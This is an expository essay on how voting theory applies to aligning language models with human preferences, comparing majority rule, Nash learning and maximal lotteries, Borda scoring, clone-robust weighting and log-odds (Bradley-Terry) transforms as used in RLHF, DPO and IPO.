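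Raters are in some ways more like judges than citizens. The 40 or so contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT chose on behalf of the model's future users, who had no part in appointing them. The fairness argument would be stronger if a developer polled a representative sample of users, because each vote would then stand for people with an equal claim to be heard, but the developer would still have to decide whom to sample. Wodak raises the same problem for democracies that divide voters into districts, where different majorities can want different things. A view held by 51 per cent of raters in one country may well be a minority view among the model's users worldwide.

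Not all philosophers who defend majority rule think the usual arguments for it succeed. Risse (2008), in *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I*, observes that groups often adopt the rule almost by default. He finds systematic weaknesses in the standard arguments for it, then asks what can still be said in its favor. Risse (2003), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, had already defended majoritarian democracy against the voting theorist Donald Saari, arguing that it is conceptually sound.

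### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

May's theorem covers only choices between two options, but a language model can choose among an enormous number of answers. Hansen quotes Kenneth Arrow's objection that with three or more options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. A supporter of Borda's rule, which DPO and RLHF roughly follow, can therefore claim the same kind of fairness. Majoritarians need another principle, and they usually adopt Condorcet's, that an answer should win if it beats each of the others head to head.

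*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defends this principle for language models using the example of five voters and three colours from the previous section. If red and blue are the only options, RLHF favours blue, which three of the five prefer. Adding green makes RLHF favour red, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by training on the votes directly, without first turning them into scores. It sets up a contest between two policies, where a policy is a model's set of probabilities for its possible answers. Each policy answers the same prompt, and a preference model trained on human votes predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to the other. Training looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

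maximise over π the minimum over π′ of the average of p(y over y′),

where y comes from π and y′ from π′. In practice, engineers approach the solution by having a model compete against versions of itself.

For a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the solution is a *maximal lottery*, a way of choosing answers at random that has an average majority margin of at least zero against every other way of choosing them. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. They note that John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists.

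If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the earlier example with 100 voters, where A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, whereas DPO nearly always gave B. Nash learning would still choose A if the developer sampled ten paraphrases of C, because A beats each of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding exact copies of an answer never changes a maximal lottery in any important way, but adding a very similar answer can.

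A small shift in a close vote can reverse the result, as a majoritarian would want. If two of the people who rank the answers A, B, C change their ranking to B, A, C, then B beats A by 51 to 49, and the model switches from always giving A to always giving B.

### When the transform makes no difference

Nash learning scores each contest by the preference share, which amounts to using the identity transform. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked what happens if the score is Ψ(p) instead. They assumed that no two answers are exactly tied, and proved that the method always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one if and only if

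- Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(½) whenever p is above one half, and
- Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) whenever p is below one half.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose A beats every other answer. A policy that always gives A scores at least Ψ(½), because its score is lowest when its opponent also gives A. Any other policy averages less than Ψ(½) against an opponent that always gives A. Always giving A is therefore the only policy that maximizes the worst-case score.

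The argument compares wins and losses only with a tie, so the size of a win does not matter. Even a transform that gave more credit for a 51 per cent win than for a 90 per cent win would pass. The identity, logit and step transforms also pass, so if there is a Condorcet winner and no penalty, it makes no difference which one a developer uses.

Shi and colleagues also looked at cases with no Condorcet winner. Voting theorists then turn to the *Smith set*, the smallest set of answers that each beat every answer outside it. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C. For any transform that is continuous at one half, the method stays within this set if and only if losses score less than ties and

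Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½) for every p.

This means a win must add exactly as much as the matching loss subtracts. The identity transform satisfies this because p + (1 − p) = 1. The logit satisfies it because reversing the odds changes only the sign of their logarithm. The step jumps at one half, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but Shi and colleagues proved separately that it passes too.

The balance condition works because it makes any policy break even against a copy of itself. Suppose a policy sometimes gives D. An opponent could copy its choices among A, B and C but never give D. That opponent would break even when the policy chose from the Smith set and come out ahead when it gave D. The policy would lose to it on average, so it could not have the best worst case.

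The condition excludes some natural-looking transforms, such as the logarithm of the share, log p. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, while each of the three beats D by 51 to 49. Always giving D scores log 0.49 at worst, or about −0.71. A policy that gives only A, B and C scores about −0.73 against an opponent that gives those three equally often. The best policy under log p is therefore always to give D, even though D loses narrowly to every other answer. This happens because the logarithm lowers the score for a large loss by much more than it raises the score for an equally large win.

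If the balance condition holds and there is no Condorcet winner, the method also has to mix several answers. If the method already chooses Condorcet winners when they exist, the weaker condition that Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) is at least 2Ψ(½) is enough for mixing in that case.

Shi and colleagues treat errors in the preference model as another transform. The Condorcet result still holds under any error that leaves every majority on the correct side of one half, and they count this as evidence that Nash learning is robust. It is robust when 90 per cent of people agree, but when only 51 per cent agree, underestimating the share by slightly more than one point is enough to give all the probability to the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues also warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee that the predicted shares for A over B and B over A add up to one, which can violate the balance condition.

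### What the penalty changes

These theorems assume no penalty for moving away from the reference model. If each policy is instead penalized by τ times its KL distance from that model, the solution has the same form as in the general objective of Azar and colleagues, except that each answer's score is averaged over the opponent's answers instead of a fixed distribution of rivals. If there are only two answers and the transform satisfies the balance condition, A's average score exceeds B's by Ψ(p) − Ψ(½), whatever the opponent does. The push is therefore [Ψ(p) − Ψ(½)]/τ, the same as under that objective, and with the identity transform a narrow majority counts exactly as much in Nash learning as in IPO. With any penalty, the transform matters again, and a narrow majority prevails completely only as the penalty approaches zero.

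*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea when the model answers a prompt, without retraining it. Its Best-of-Nash algorithm samples a set of answers from an existing model, uses a preference model to predict how preferences would split between each pair, and solves for the maximal lottery among the samples. If one sampled answer beats all the others by 51 to 49, the algorithm always returns it. On three preference data sets, this method and a faster variant did much better than the original model, and they matched a fine-tuned model's win rate on one of the three, a summarisation task.

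Hosseini and colleagues measure error by the *duality gap*, which is the largest share any rival could win against a policy minus the smallest share the policy could win against any rival. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49 and a policy always gives B. Its duality gap is 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02, where zero is a perfect score. The exact solution would always give A because 51 per cent is a majority, yet always giving B counts as only a very small error.

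### Working through a cycle

In a cycle, the choice of transform matters even without a penalty. Suppose 21 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C; 49 rank them B, C, A; and 30 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 79 to 21. The majority margins are 2, 40 and 58 points.

A maximal lottery has to break even against each answer. Against A, it gains when it gives C and loses when it gives B, so under the identity transform

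probability of C × 58 = probability of B × 2.

The matching equation for an opponent that always gives B is

probability of A × 2 = probability of C × 40.

Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. Under the step transform, every win counts the same, so the three answers are equally likely.

| Transform | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 40% | 58% | 2% |
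| Logit | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Step | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

B is very nearly a Condorcet winner, since it loses only to A, by 2 points. The identity and logit transforms give B the most probability, but the step transform makes C as likely as B, even though 70 per cent of people prefer B to C.

Suppose two of the people who rank the answers C, A, B change to C, B, A. B then beats A by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, and all three transforms give it 100 per cent. Under the identity transform, these two votes raise B's probability from 58 to 100 per cent. Using the margins in Nash learning softens the effect of a close vote within a cycle, but the probability can still jump when a majority changes sides.

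Voting theorists have studied this choice for decades. In 1984 Fishburn described a family of lotteries obtained by applying a function to the majority margins. The identity and step lotteries both belong to it. In 2016 Brandl, Brandt and Seedig showed that two consistency conditions single out the identity version.

One of their conditions is that if every voter ranks a group of similar answers next to one another, the probability of choosing from that group should not depend on how many answers it contains. Any transform that satisfies the balance condition also satisfies this one, because the same share of voters prefers each answer in the group to any given answer outside it.

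The condition that separates the transforms is that a lottery that is best for each of two groups of voters should also be best for the two groups combined. The identity transform satisfies this condition because the combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group cannot lose on average in the combined group.

The step transform fails because two groups that each produce an even mixture of answers can produce a single answer when their votes are combined. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. A second group of 100 has the same preferences with B and C exchanged. Each group has a cycle, so the step transform gives each answer a probability of one third in both. But in the combined group, A beats both B and C by 120 to 80, so A gets all the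 probability.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also cites a result by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions. These results give majoritarians a good reason to use margins when there is a cycle. They do not weaken the claim that a Condorcet winner should always win, because the identity lottery also always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

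### Permanent minorities

The most serious objection to the majoritarian view is that the same people may lose every time. Waldron finds an informal defence of majority rule in Alexis de Tocqueville: people accept defeat because they may be in the majority next time. This defence works only if different people lose on different questions.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the preferences of 100 people, who split 51 to 49 on each of 1,000 questions. If people's opinions on different questions are unrelated, a typical person is on the winning side about 510 times. If the same 49 people vote together every time, they never win, and the other 51 win all 1,000. The preference shares are identical in the two cases, so a transform applied to each question separately can't distinguish them. A milder transform would only reduce how much people lose when they are outvoted, in both cases.

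Waldron replies that losing a vote is not the same as being tyrannised. He distinguishes a *decisional minority*, the people who voted for the losing side, from a *topical minority*, a group that the decision disadvantages. A dissenting judge, for example, loses the vote but is not oppressed. He accepts that majorities can act tyrannically, and gives the American Fugitive Slave Acts as an example. But even when the losing voters belong to the disadvantaged group, he thinks that imposing the disadvantage may be fair, or that people may reasonably disagree about whether it is.

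Waldron's distinction helps with some training data. People who always prefer shorter answers and always lose have a complaint, but not a serious one. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, students need a chatbot to tell them about the Pell Grant, but its other users would rather not hear about it. Those students belong to both kinds of minority. A majoritarian could protect them with a rule that exempts some questions from the vote, much as constitutional courts limit what legislatures can do. Someone would then have to choose those questions, and choosing them by majority vote would bring the problem back.

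Saunders argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that treating people equally doesn't require majority rule, because drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide also treats every voter equally. In the example with a permanent minority, if a new ballot were drawn each time the model answered, the 49 people would get their preferred answer 49 per cent of the time instead of never. On average, 50.02 per cent of people would get the answer they wanted, compared with 51 per cent under majority rule.

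The political theorist Mineur replies, according to a review in La Vie des idées, that drawing one ballot at random gives everyone an equal vote, but majority rule also gives everyone an equal share in making the decision. This argument is strong for a law or a court case, where a single ballot would settle the matter and the others would count for nothing. It is weaker for a model that answers the same question thousands of times, because over many draws each person's ballot would decide about the same number of answers.

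## The view that the push should grow in step with the margin

Drawing ballots at random treats voters equally by giving each ballot the same chance of deciding. Training with the identity transform also treats them equally, because every vote moves the model by the same amount, however opinion is divided. The push is (p − ½)/τ, so a 2-point margin produces a tenth of the push of a 20-point margin.

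### The weight of one vote

The weight of one more vote is the slope of the push as the share p rises. For the identity transform the slope is 1/τ everywhere. For the logit it is 1/τ times

d/dp log(p/(1 − p)) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The step is flat except at one half, where the push jumps. Each entry in the table is the weight of a vote multiplied by τ. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because changing τ rescales the whole column.

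| Share preferring A | Step | Identity | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The vote decides everything | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 99% | 0 | 1 | 101 |

All three transforms give equal weight to two people who vote on the same question, but they differ in how they weight votes on different questions. Under the logit, a vote counts about 25 times as much on a question where 99 per cent agree as on one where opinion is evenly split. The identity transform gives a person the same influence on every question.

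Azar and colleagues noticed that the logit gives a small rise in a share near 100 per cent as much weight as a larger rise near 50, and thought this might be undesirable. They worried that a model would fit a handful of votes too closely. They do not make the argument from equality, which is an inference from the formulas.

Equal weights also let a developer pool votes without changing the result. Suppose two countries have equally many voters, and 50 per cent prefer A in the first and 98 per cent in the second, or 74 per cent overall. Under the identity transform, the countries' separate pushes are 0 and 0.48/τ, which average 0.24/τ, the same as the push from the combined vote. Under the logit, the separate pushes average 1.95/τ, but the combined vote gives only 1.05/τ. Among continuous rules, only a push that rises in a straight line with the share always makes the average match the combined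 vote.

One objection is that users experience how often the model gives each answer, not the log-odds. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the 51st vote out of 100 raises A's frequency from 50 to 52.5 per cent under the identity transform, while the 91st raises it only from 98.2 to 98.4. On this scale, the logit with τ at 1 counts votes equally, since each vote adds exactly one percentage point. A supporter of the identity transform can reply that frequencies also depend on the reference model, which nobody voted on, and that the push isolates what the votes contributed. This reply is reasonable, but the identity transform still counts votes equally on only one of two plausible scales.

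Heavy weights near unanimity also cause a practical problem. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how an error in one share affects other pairs in a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer A to C and 2 per cent prefer C to B. If one model learns the first share as 98.01 per cent and another as 99.99 per cent, their formula implies that 50 per cent prefer A to B in the first model and 99.5 per cent in the second. (The paper gives 96 per cent for the second.) With the identity transform, scores are averages of shares, so a small error in one share has only a small effect.

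### Adding up margins

When there are several answers and the developer samples them equally often, the identity push between A and B is proportional to the difference in their Borda scores. Each voter who ranks A directly above B adds one point to A's lead, each voter who ranks A above B with one other answer between them adds two, and so on.

The economist Peyton Young gave the best-known axiomatic defence of Borda's rule in 1974. His central condition is consistency, which requires that an answer that comes first in each of several groups of voters also come first when the groups vote together. Borda's rule meets this condition because an answer's total score is the sum of its scores in the separate groups. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls consistency a very strong condition. Young showed in 1975 that, among rules that treat all voters alike and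 all options alike, only scoring rules satisfy it. These rules award a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking.

Scoring rules include plurality voting, where only first places earn points. Young excluded plurality voting with a further condition, that all the answers must tie if every pair of them is tied head to head. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and Borda's rule gives all three answers the same score, but under plurality B loses because nobody ranked it first. Young's last condition is that when there is only one voter, their favourite must win.

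Others defend Borda's rule instead because it uses more of the information in voters' rankings. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that a rule based only on first places ignores how voters rank everything else, and that pairwise votes also lose information about whole rankings. Borda's rule can in fact be calculated from pairwise vote shares, but it uses the size of each share, while a count of head-to-head victories uses only which option won.

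Using the size of each share makes the result steadier. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, note that a Borda winner always exists, while a standard data set for ranking search results has no Condorcet winner. They add that the Borda winner is more robust to errors in the estimated shares. An error of 2 points can reverse a 51 to 49 contest and change the Condorcet winner, but among ten equally common answers, the same error moves a Borda score by only a fifth of a point.

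### How a ranking might reveal intensity

Maskin's argument for Borda's rule starts from Kenneth Arrow's proof, around 1950, that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, put x above y if everyone does, and not let one person dictate the result. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how individuals rank those two.

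The usual defence of independence is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich, whom 60 per cent of voters prefer to Trump. Maskin agrees that a good rule should prevent this, but thinks Arrow's independence condition is stronger than necessary and excludes information about how strongly people feel.

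He illustrates the point with two elections. In the first, 45 voters rank A, C, B and 55 rank B, A, C. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A scores 245, B 210 and C 145. In the second, the 45 voters rank A, B, C instead. A still has 245 points but B now has 255, so B wins. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the change of winner violates independence. Under the identity transform, the push for A over B falls from 0.117/τ to −0.033/τ.

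Maskin thinks the change can be justified because a voter who ranks C between A and B probably sees a bigger difference between A and B than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

1. An outside observer sees a voter's ranking but not the utilities behind it, meaning how much the voter values each answer.
2. The observer has no advance knowledge that distinguishes the three answers, so any given set of utilities is equally likely to belong to them in any order. Maskin calls this exchangeability.
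3. Suppose the three utilities are 10, 6 and 1, and the voter prefers A to B. If C lies between them, A must be worth 10 and B 1, a gap of 9. If C is below both, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4. If C is above both, it is 6 − 1 = 5.
4. The gap is largest with C in the middle whatever three numbers we choose, so it is also largest on average.

Borda's rule counts the gap as two places when C is in the middle and as one place otherwise. For any three numbers, including those in the example, the largest gap is the sum of the two smaller ones. A ratio of two to one is therefore right on average if the two smaller gaps are equal on average. Exchangeability does not guarantee that they are equal on average, and Maskin acknowledges that the observer cannot compare them.

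Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. Under his *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the group's ranking of two options must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of options between them. Plurality voting still fails, because moving Rubio from first place to last changes the winner without changing the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump. Maskin proved that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that meets this condition, works for every set of rankings, treats all voters equally and all options equally, responds positively to added support, and satisfies a mild version of Young's consistency.

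A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose every voter ranks the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. If a third of voters hold each ranking, the answers are in symmetrical positions and must tie. The first and third rankings both put A directly above B, so moving voters from one to the other cannot affect how A compares with B. A and B must therefore tie whenever exactly a third of voters hold the second ranking, and B must win when more than a third do. B can beat A with 34 per cent of the vote against 66 because all of B's supporters rank C between B and A.

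Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in preferences not affect the outcome too much. The result still requires consistency. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), Gabriel Gendler devised a rule other than Borda for three options that meets all of Maskin's conditions except consistency.

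### Why critics doubt the inference

The inference concerns the gaps within one person's ranking, but Borda's rule also compares gaps between people. One voter who ranks A two places above B cancels two voters who rank B one place above A. Maskin points out that none of his conditions involves such comparisons on its own, and that they follow only from the conditions together. A person who sees little difference among three answers can still rank two of them two places apart, and that gap outweighs the one-place gap of someone with a strong preference.

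Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an answer's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own distribution of utilities. A low-income student may value information about the Pell Grant a hundred times as much as anything else the chatbot could mention, but it can rank no higher than first on that student's list. Borda's rule therefore tends to underweight extreme utilities. The researchers don't consider this always bad, since a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that Borda scores put answers in the same order as average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case violates that condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

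Voters can also fake intensity. In Maskin's second election, B wins when 45 voters honestly rank A, B, C. If those voters claim to rank A, C, B, they recreate the first election and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive to misreport under RLHF, which also ranks answers by Borda score. Maskin relies on rankings because no experiment can check a person's stated intensity, but it is also hard to verify that a ranking is honest when people know how the developer will use it.

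Even if the inference is sound, it doesn't settle how a developer should treat a single pair of answers. With only two answers, no third can rank between them, and Borda's rule reduces to majority rule. Maskin's theorem also determines only the order of the answers. DPO and IPO produce the same order under ideal conditions, so the theorem supports both equally. The case for the identity transform's spacing therefore has to rest on equal weights and pooling. Halpern and colleagues show that, on a single pair, vote shares reliably identify the answer with higher average utility only if each person's chance of voting for A rises linearly with how much more they value A than the other answer.

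### Five voters and three colours

The colour example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is a hard case for Borda's rule. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red has the highest Borda score, although a majority put blue first.

Suppose the reference model outputs all the colours equally often and τ is 0.1. If red and blue are the only options, IPO makes the model output blue 73.1 per cent of the time. Adding green reduces blue to 33.1 per cent and raises red from 26.9 to 64.6 per cent.

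On Maskin's reading, red leads by 4 to 3, because red's two supporters each rank red two places above blue, while blue's three supporters each rank blue only one place above red. This is the right result if the three value blue at 10, red at 9 and green at 0, and the two value red at 10, green at 5 and blue at 0, since red then has a total of 47 and blue 30. But the same rankings are also consistent with utilities that favor blue. If the three value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, and the two value red at 10, green at 9 and blue at 8, blue has 46 and red 23.

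The outcome also depends on how often the developer samples green, because red leads only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. A narrower majority is easier to overturn. In the earlier example with 100 voters, a third answer reversed a 51 to 49 result once it made up just over one in forty of the samples.

### Near-copies

Every voter in the colour example ranks green directly below red. Voting theorists call options that every voter ranks next to one another *clones*. The rankings would look the same if "green" were the red answer with a spelling mistake, and the two-place gap would then show only that somebody had added a worse copy of red. C is also a clone of A in Maskin's first election, which A wins. An observer who knew that C was a copy of A would expect their utilities to be close, so exchangeability would fail and the observer could infer almost nothing about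 intensity from C's position.

Copies of an option can change the result even if people are evenly divided between the copies. If the developer adds two paraphrases of blue to the three colours, red and blue tie on Borda score, and adding a third puts blue ahead.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this weakness into a formal test. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, when an answer very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal scores and the other scores barely change. The paper proves that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test. Its remedy represents answers as points in a space and gives each a weight, w, equal to the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data.

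Their illustration uses a square with answers at three of its corners. The answer at the middle corner has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a new answer very close to one of the outer ones cuts that answer's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. The weight of the other outer answer falls slightly, to 0.34, and that of the middle answer to 0.24. The two near-copies have a combined weight of 0.42, little more than the 0.375 the original had alone.

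Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both answers. The fitted scores rank answers by a weighted Borda score,

sum over z of w(z) × p(y over z),

and Procaccia and colleagues proved that the resulting method is robust to approximate clones. The same weights would work for the identity transform if they replaced μ, the distribution of rival answers.

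Procaccia and colleagues tested the remedy on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score on the original data, but adding near-copies put art first. With weighted training, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average scores. The test shows that copies can change a learned ranking, but not how often they do in practice. Procaccia and colleagues caution that real descriptions may not divide so neatly by topic. Their theory also assumes many votes on every pair, whereas each answer in the test appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers before counting votes.

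The proof also assumes that people divide almost evenly between nearly identical answers, and a spelling mistake can break that assumption. Suppose red and its misspelled copy each have a weight of one quarter, and blue has a weight of one half. If everyone prefers the correct spelling of red, red's weighted score is 57.5 per cent and blue's is 55 per cent, so red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue.

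Someone must also decide which answers count as close. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the embedding (the numbers that represent each text), the measure of distance and the space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues add that other weighting schemes could serve the same purpose. A measure that placed "you should" and "you should not" close together because they share most of their words would treat opposite moral advice as nearly identical. The weights reflect how much of the space an answer occupies rather than how sensible it is, so a strange answer far from all the others can receive a large weight. In the colour example, red beats blue whenever green's weight is above a fifth, so the choice of distance measure can determine which colour wins.

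### Broad acceptability

Defenders of Borda's rule can drop the claim about intensity and still argue that an assistant shared by millions should give answers most of them can accept. Two of the five people in the colour example put blue last, but nobody puts red last, so red is the compromise. This argument has some force for a model that gives everyone answers from the same distribution, since the people who dislike an answer will keep receiving it.

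But Borda's rule does not guarantee such a compromise. If 70 people rank A, B, C and 30 rank B, C, A, then A wins although 30 people put it last. A compromise that everyone ranks second may not win either. Suppose A argues for one side of a moral dispute, C argues for the other, and B presents both fairly. If 51 people rank A, B, C and 49 rank C, B, A, and a first place earns two points and a second place one, then A scores 102, B 100 and C 98. Because these scores are so close, the identity transform would barely change how often the model gives each answer.

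The balanced answer does much better if the developer adds a fourth answer that both sides rank below it but above the opposing argument. With three points for a first place, B scores 200, A 153, C 147 and the new answer 100, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the first three. The developer's choice of which answers people compare therefore affects how strongly Borda's rule favours a widely acceptable one.

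## The view that the push should follow the log-odds

Supporters of the logit transform accept that a vote counts for more when opinion is nearly unanimous, because they treat votes as measurements. On this view, each answer has a value, people judge it with some error, and the share who prefer answer A to answer B indicates how much better A is. If the errors take a particular form, the log-odds of that share equal the difference in value.

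### Votes as noisy measurements

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea in 1927. A person comparing two items perceives each one's true value plus a random error, and picks whichever seems better. Write v(A) and v(B) for the true values. A person picks A whenever the error in B's favour, minus the error in A's favour, is less than v(A) − v(B). The share preferring A is therefore

p = F(v(A) − v(B)),

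where F(x) is the chance that the difference between the errors is less than x. The inverse of F turns the share back into the gap in value, so the transform that recovers value depends on the errors.

Thurstone assumed that errors follow the normal bell curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic alternative to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was rating chess players at about the same time. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength, s, and set A's chance of beating B at s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). This is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Under Zermelo's rule the odds are s(A)/s(B), so if we define value as the logarithm of strength,

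log(p/(1 − p)) = v(A) − v(B).

By the 1960s statisticians had connected this rule to Thurstone's errors. It holds if each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model for reward models from that condition.

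Because gaps in value add up, a developer can place answers on one scale without comparing every pair.

The measurement view also gives a reason to make the push proportional to the log-odds. If RLHF's scores are the true values, an answer that is ahead by twice as much gets twice the push. A 51 per cent majority then implies that A is better by only 0.04, compared with 1.1 for a 75 per cent majority.

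On this account, people's mistakes reveal how much better one answer is than another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. With either prize, people who never err prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, so their votes on the outcomes don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. People who sometimes err do so less often when the gap in value is larger, so their error rates reveal the relative sizes of the gaps.

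### Other errors give other transforms

The log-odds recover value only if the errors have the right distribution. With normal errors, the correct transform is the *probit*, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If the difference between the errors is spread evenly over a range, the share rises linearly with the gap, and the identity transform recovers value. The table shows the gap that each assumption implies, as a multiple of the gap at 75 per cent.

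| Difference between the errors | Transform | 51% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Identity | 0.040 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Normal | Probit | 0.037 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Logistic | Logit | 0.036 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The probit falls between the other two transforms, which differ mainly near unanimity. Hamilton and colleagues report psychological rationales for both normal and logistic errors, in which an impression results from many small stimuli. If people respond to the average stimulus, their errors will be roughly normal. If they respond to the strongest one, the errors usually follow a Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two independent Gumbel errors with the same scale is logistic. Neither explanation obviously describes someone comparing two chatbot answers.

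In principle, votes can show which transform is correct, because only the correct one makes gaps add up across pairs. If 90 per cent prefer A to B and 90 per cent prefer B to C, the logit predicts that 98.8 per cent prefer A to C, and the probit predicts 99.5 per cent. Telling these predictions apart would take hundreds of votes between A and C alone. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the logit in particular.

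Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tested what happens when the logistic assumption is wrong. Each of the 1,000 simulated runs had ten possible answers and 1,000 recorded preferences. Half the choices followed a logistic curve shifted one way and half followed one shifted the other way, which flattens the combined curve in the middle. DPO did well with no shift and got worse as the shift grew. Kallus also tested methods that assume only that a larger gap in value produces a larger share of the votes. The best of these, which estimates the curve from the votes during training, matched or beat DPO throughout.

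The size of raters' errors matters as well as their shape. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2. Raters whose errors have the standard size prefer the better answer 88 per cent of the time, but raters whose errors are twice as large prefer it only 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 2 for the first group and 1 for the second, although the answers are the same. Log-odds therefore measure value in units of the typical error, and we can compare them between prompts only if raters are equally reliable on each.

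Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *MallowsPO* that judgements are noisier on some prompts than on others, since people agree about 1 + 1 much more than about the best American city to live in. One of their methods multiplies the score gap inside DPO's loss by a factor for each prompt, which is near zero where opinion is widely dispersed. They say that this reduces the weight of votes on such prompts, and it does slow the early steps of training. At the loss's minimum, however, the push is the log-odds divided by τ times the factor, so the same 60 per cent share produces a larger push on a contested prompt. This follows from the measurement view, because a 60 per cent share implies a larger gap when judgements are noisier, but it is the opposite of what someone would want if they hoped contested questions would move the model less.

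Careless votes would change the transform again. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models language models' choices as a mixture of coin flips and Bradley-Terry choices. If one human vote in ten were a coin flip and the rest followed Bradley-Terry, the worse answer would get at least 5 per cent of the votes, however bad it was. A 90 per cent share would then imply a gap of 2.8 instead of 2.2, and a 95 per cent share would imply an infinite gap.

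### Unanimous votes and overfitting

Azar and colleagues raised the main objection to the logit, which concerns shares near 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 99 to 99.33. A supporter of the logit can reply that the second rise removes a third of the dissenting votes, which is a real sign of a larger gap if those votes are errors. But developers rarely have enough votes to distinguish 99 from 99.33 per cent.

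Azar and colleagues point out that a preference held by 80 per cent of people can easily look unanimous when only a few have voted. With three raters, all three choose the majority's answer 51 per cent of the time. A model trained on those votes with DPO then never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty, for the reasons given earlier.

They demonstrated the problem with three possible answers and no language model. In one experiment, the data were three votes: A over B, B over C, and A over C. They trained a small table of probabilities with DPO and with IPO, using 18,000 steps and ten random seeds for each penalty. DPO converged on always giving A at every penalty they tried, while IPO stayed close to the even starting probabilities when the penalty was strong. This matches IPO's formula, in which A's probability rises only from 33 to 45 per cent when the penalty τ is 1.

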